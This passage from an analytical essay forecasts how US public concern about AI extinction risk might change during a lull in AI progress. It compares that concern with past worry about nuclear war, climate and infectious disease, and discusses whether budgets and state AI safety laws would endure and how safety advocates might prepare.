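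| If a new lull repeated | Starting from | Concern would reach | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov's extinction concern, 2023–24 | 45% (spring 2026) | About 35% | 20 months |
| Pew's general concern, 2023–25 | 52% (June 2026) | 50% or 51% | One to two years |
| YouGov's extinction concern, 2025–26 | 45% (spring 2026) | About 47% | Nine months |

Allowing for sampling error alone, the 35% in the first row could be about 31% to 39%. Even at 31%, nearly a third of Americans would be worried that AI could end the human race.

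The length of the lull matters a great deal. The two lulls so far lasted about 11 and 15 weeks, or two and a half and three and a half months. At half a point a month, they would have lowered concern by

first lull: 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 points

second lull: 3.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 points

No ordinary poll could detect such a change. The margin of error for a difference between two YouGov polls is about 5.5 points, so a lull would have to last 11 months before a fall at this rate could be distinguished from chance. Shorter lulls could therefore be lowering worry every time without anyone being able to show it.

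The ten-point forecast also depends on several assumptions, and the weakest is that a lull caused the earlier fall in concern. Much of that fall probably came before the press reported any slowdown, and fading novelty explains its timing better. For the pattern to repeat, the novelty of something else would have to fade. The warnings of September 2026 are an obvious candidate, because extinction concern probably rose that month and some of the rise may wear off whatever AI does next. A drop in 2027 might therefore have happened anyway, even if it coincided with the market crash or a dull year for new models.

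Using the old rate also assumes that pollsters won't change their questionnaires, as YouGov did between 2023 and 2024, and that the same kinds of people are worried now as before. Since 2023, extinction concern has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. If liberals are worried partly because they don't trust the Trump administration to control AI, a stall would do little to calm them, but a new president might.

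Finally, the forecast leaves out other events, such as a serious accident, a wave of layoffs or a recession. If progress seemed to stall for a year, a reasonable guess is that concern would fall by up to six points, but a small rise would not be very surprising.

### Three dangers that seemed to recede

The record on AI covers only four years, so this section compares it with concern about older dangers. Gallup's figures on nuclear war come from Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*. Most of the climate figures come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, and the disease figures come from Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* (2025).

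| Question | Before the fall | Lowest reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is likely to be in a nuclear war within ten years | 48% (April 1982) | 28% (1991) | 37% (1998) |
| Worry a great deal about global warming | 41% (2007) | 25% (2011) | 44% (2026) |
| Infectious disease is a major threat (nine advanced economies) | 74% (2020) | 50% (2025) | None |

Each figure fell by between a third and about two-fifths of its starting level. A similar fall from 45% would leave extinction concern between 26% and 30%, below the forecast based on YouGov's polls. But those falls took four to nine years, and these three dangers are on the list because worry about them fell. A list of dangers that people never stopped worrying about would give a different estimate.

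Fear of nuclear war did not follow publicity about it. The television film *The Day After* and the theory of nuclear winter both reached American homes in late 1983, but expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already declining, according to Powell's master's thesis at the University of Chicago. The fear was also linked to behavior. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), which used telephone surveys from 1990, found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to save money, even after allowing for income and other differences.

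Worry about nuclear weapons has also revived. In a more recent poll, YouGov found that 39% of Americans would support dismantling all US nuclear weapons, up from 29% in 2016.

This comparison fails in an important way, because people had good reasons to feel safer once the Cold War ended and the two sides agreed to cut their arsenals. A stall in AI would be much less reassuring, since the existing models would still be there and a single new idea could restart progress.

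Climate worry is a closer match in one respect, because it fell while the danger kept growing. The usual explanation is the recession that began at the end of 2007. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen compared Google searches from 2004 to 2010 and concluded that rising concern about unemployment displaced concern about climate change. But Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020* reports that in surveys from the recession, people without jobs did not differ from people with them in their views on climate change. The recession could still have affected everyone, since people who kept their jobs were also reading about the crash.

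Opponents of climate policy thought the decline in concern would last. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group sceptical of climate science, called it part of the "long-term slide of this issue into irrelevance" in the institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*. He said alarmists had exaggerated and the public had seen through them. But by 2017, 45% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change, more than before the recession.

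The recovery differed by party. Gallup found that between 2009–2016 and the period since 2017, the average share of people who worried a great deal rose from 49% to 69% among Democrats and from 29% to 45% among independents, but fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans. The Republican figure was 6% in 2026. If fear of AI dipped and then recovered in the same way, the national average could hide a decline in one party.

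But worry about AI might fall further in a stall than climate worry did, because a stall would change what people believe about the problem itself. The fall in climate worry did not begin with a belief that the climate had stopped warming. The climate comparison best fits a stall caused by an investment crash, which could also cause a recession and give people more urgent things to worry about.

Concern about disease fell even though COVID-19 had killed millions of people. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans see different global threats facing the country now* (2022), the share of Americans who called infectious disease a major threat fell from 76% in March 2020 to 57% two years later. In 2022, 70% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans held that view. Concern in Germany fell later and by more. The share there went from 55% in 2020 to 49% in 2022 and 28% in 2025, according to Pew Research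 Center's *Spread of infectious diseases as a threat* (2025).

AI has caused nothing comparable to COVID-19. People should stay worried longer about a disaster they lived through than about one they have only been warned of, so this comparison probably makes concern about AI look more durable than it is. But vaccines had made COVID-19 less deadly, which gave people a reason to relax, and a stall in AI might not give them one.

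### Money and laws after attention fades

Increases in spending on pandemic preparedness don't always last. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* tracks American funding to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks. That funding jumped to $1.34 billion in the 2015 budget year, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but was back to between $400 million and $500 million in the years just before COVID-19. It then reached $1.67 billion in 2021, including $1 billion in one-off emergency money.

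This time it did not fall all the way back. KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025) gives $1.25 billion for 2024 and $1.1 billion for 2026. That is about a third below the peak but more than twice the pre-pandemic level, without adjusting for inflation. Regular funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention followed a similar path, rising in 2022 and 2023 and staying roughly flat since, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

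Work can stop even while its budget remains in place. KFF reports that the Trump administration cancelled or suspended projects that Congress had funded. It also reports that the administration dissolved the US Agency for International Development, where the staff working on outbreaks overseas had already fallen from about 50 to six. A speaker introducing CSIS's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness* described a cycle of crisis, complacency and "some level of amnesia". In May 2026, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* concluded that the world was no safer from pandemics.

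Laws should outlast budgets, because a budget needs new votes every year, while a law stays in force until somebody repeals it. Governments also tend to act when interest is highest. Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that they create and reorganise agencies mostly at or just after the peak of public concern. If so, the agencies and rules that exist after a scare reflect past levels of concern.

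State laws on AI are the US measures most likely to stay in place if concern fell. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

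California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, during the lull that followed GPT-5. Legislators had started work on the bill at the beginning of that year, before the lull, and did not drop it once the lull began.

None of these laws has faced a long period of public indifference, and two of the three have not taken effect. Congress could override them, and a state could stop enforcing its law without repealing it, much as the federal government left health money unspent. A company can also comply by filing the required reports, even if nobody reads them.

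Lawmakers can loosen a law without repealing it, as the European Union (EU) did when it delayed part of its AI Act. The act would have imposed duties in August 2026 on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. The reporter Jordan Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an amendment moved the deadline for most of these systems to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, gives 2028 as the year the whole law will apply.

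A lull can't explain the delay. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, as the GPT-5 lull was ending, but Parliament adopted it in June 2026, when AI was advancing quickly. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the arguments politicians used: simpler rules, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. Those arguments don't depend on whether AI is improving, and they may even grow stronger when it is, if politicians think Europe is falling behind.

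The EU loosened duties that would have cost many ordinary businesses money, but kept or tightened rules that affect fewer companies or address an obvious harm. Mills notes that the amendment left in place the August 2026 start date for enforcing rules on general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to catastrophic risk. It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

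### Which worries would outlast a stall?

Jobs are the most obvious source of lasting concern, because companies can keep replacing workers with the models they already have. Most firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so layoffs could continue long after the models stopped improving.

Fears about jobs are less steady than they look, though. In August 2024, 48% of American workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. By June 2025, only 31% did, a much larger drop than chance would produce. The share worried about their own job or hours was almost the same in both polls. Expectations about the job market can evidently change quickly for reasons that have little to do with people's own situations, and they could change again if predicted layoffs did not happen.

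Data centres would keep using electricity and water during a stall in research. Croucher cites work published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research which found that data centres raise electricity prices more for households than for businesses. Concern about data centres would probably continue through a year of disappointing models. In an investment crash, however, companies would build fewer of these centres, and Croucher expects slower construction to ease the political pressure.

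Incidents matter most for fear of catastrophe, because an AI agent that breaks into a computer system makes loss of control easier to imagine. Such incidents could happen even if models stopped improving. The agents of 2026 can already break into computer systems, more people would be using them each year, and criminals would have longer to learn what the agents can do. If companies were improving their models out of public view, the public might find out through an incident.

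A crisis could also lead people to vote on their worries about AI, as Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested in a discussion of The Argument's poll. A stall would not rule that out, though it might give governments more time to prepare.

Anger about jobs and data centres has little to do with extinction, so in a stall it could keep general concern near its present level while fewer people thought about human survival. Pew could again find general concern flat while YouGov found another ten-point fall in concern about extinction. Politicians would still hear complaints about AI, but from people who wanted lower electricity bills and protection for workers rather than tests for dangerous capabilities.

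Leicht expects something like this if the AI bubble bursts. He thinks catastrophic-risk policy would suffer because it depends on a belief in very fast progress, and that populists in both parties would find it easier to attack the industry as a whole.

### What supporters of AI safety laws could do

People who want governments to guard against catastrophe disagree about how to prepare for a stall. Some would pass laws now, while attention is high. Hogwood's finding supports this approach, as does the fact that Congress raised regular health funding after COVID-19 and mostly kept it there. A law that applies only to very capable models would also do little harm if nobody ever builds such models.

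The objection is that laws written in a hurry are often bad. Raposo thinks the EU's rules for high-risk systems demanded too much from the start, and that the delay allowed more time but didn't fix them. Opponents can also cite a flawed law when arguing against the next one. High attention doesn't guarantee results either. The alarm in Congress in September 2026 led to many proposals but no quick legislation.

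Others want to build support that does not depend on rapid AI progress. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* proposes funding a movement outside the AI safety community, arguing that safety researchers have worked closely with AI companies and neglected people whom AI has already harmed. Workers, parents and people living near data centres would still have reasons to organise in a year without a startling AI release. A crash might even help them by leaving AI companies with less money for lobbying.

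But allies who care about other things may win laws that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Blocking a data centre in one town doesn't make any model safer, and the company can build elsewhere. Leicht worries that a populist campaign would undo careful policy along with the industry's privileges. A broad coalition could also split if the companies offered one group what it wanted, such as cheaper electricity or payments to artists.

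The third approach is to stop staking credibility on predictions about the next few years. *What happens if we have another AI winter* says a crash could make people who have warned about AI look like "alarmists", and asks what happens if 2030 arrives without AGI. (An AI winter is a long period in which funding and interest dry up.) *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* makes a similar point about effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and says a crash may discredit the idea that AGI is imminent.

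During the lull of late 2024, *Progressive "Groups", AI, and Diminishing Returns* claimed that public opinion had "shifted completely" within a week of a Bloomberg article about disappointing models, and predicted that AI safety would soon lose its support. Polls from that winter show no such collapse. During the next lull, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others were still worried, and they explained why in interviews that the journalist Garrison Lovely introduced in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

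Caution about dates also has drawbacks. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 should expect to look wrong four times out of five, but still has good reason to speak up, because lawmakers need that information. Vaguer warnings may also achieve less. Coxon's warning about this decade alarmed Congress within days, and a warning about "some point this century" probably would not have.

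Leicht doubts that advocates can protect themselves by qualifying their claims now, because sceptics would treat every qualification as an admission that the bubble is about to burst. He advises people whose arguments rested on rapid progress to keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when the conversation picks up. That might preserve their reputations if the technology had slowed, but if it were still improving inside the companies, they would be going quiet when the public had almost no other way to learn of the progress.
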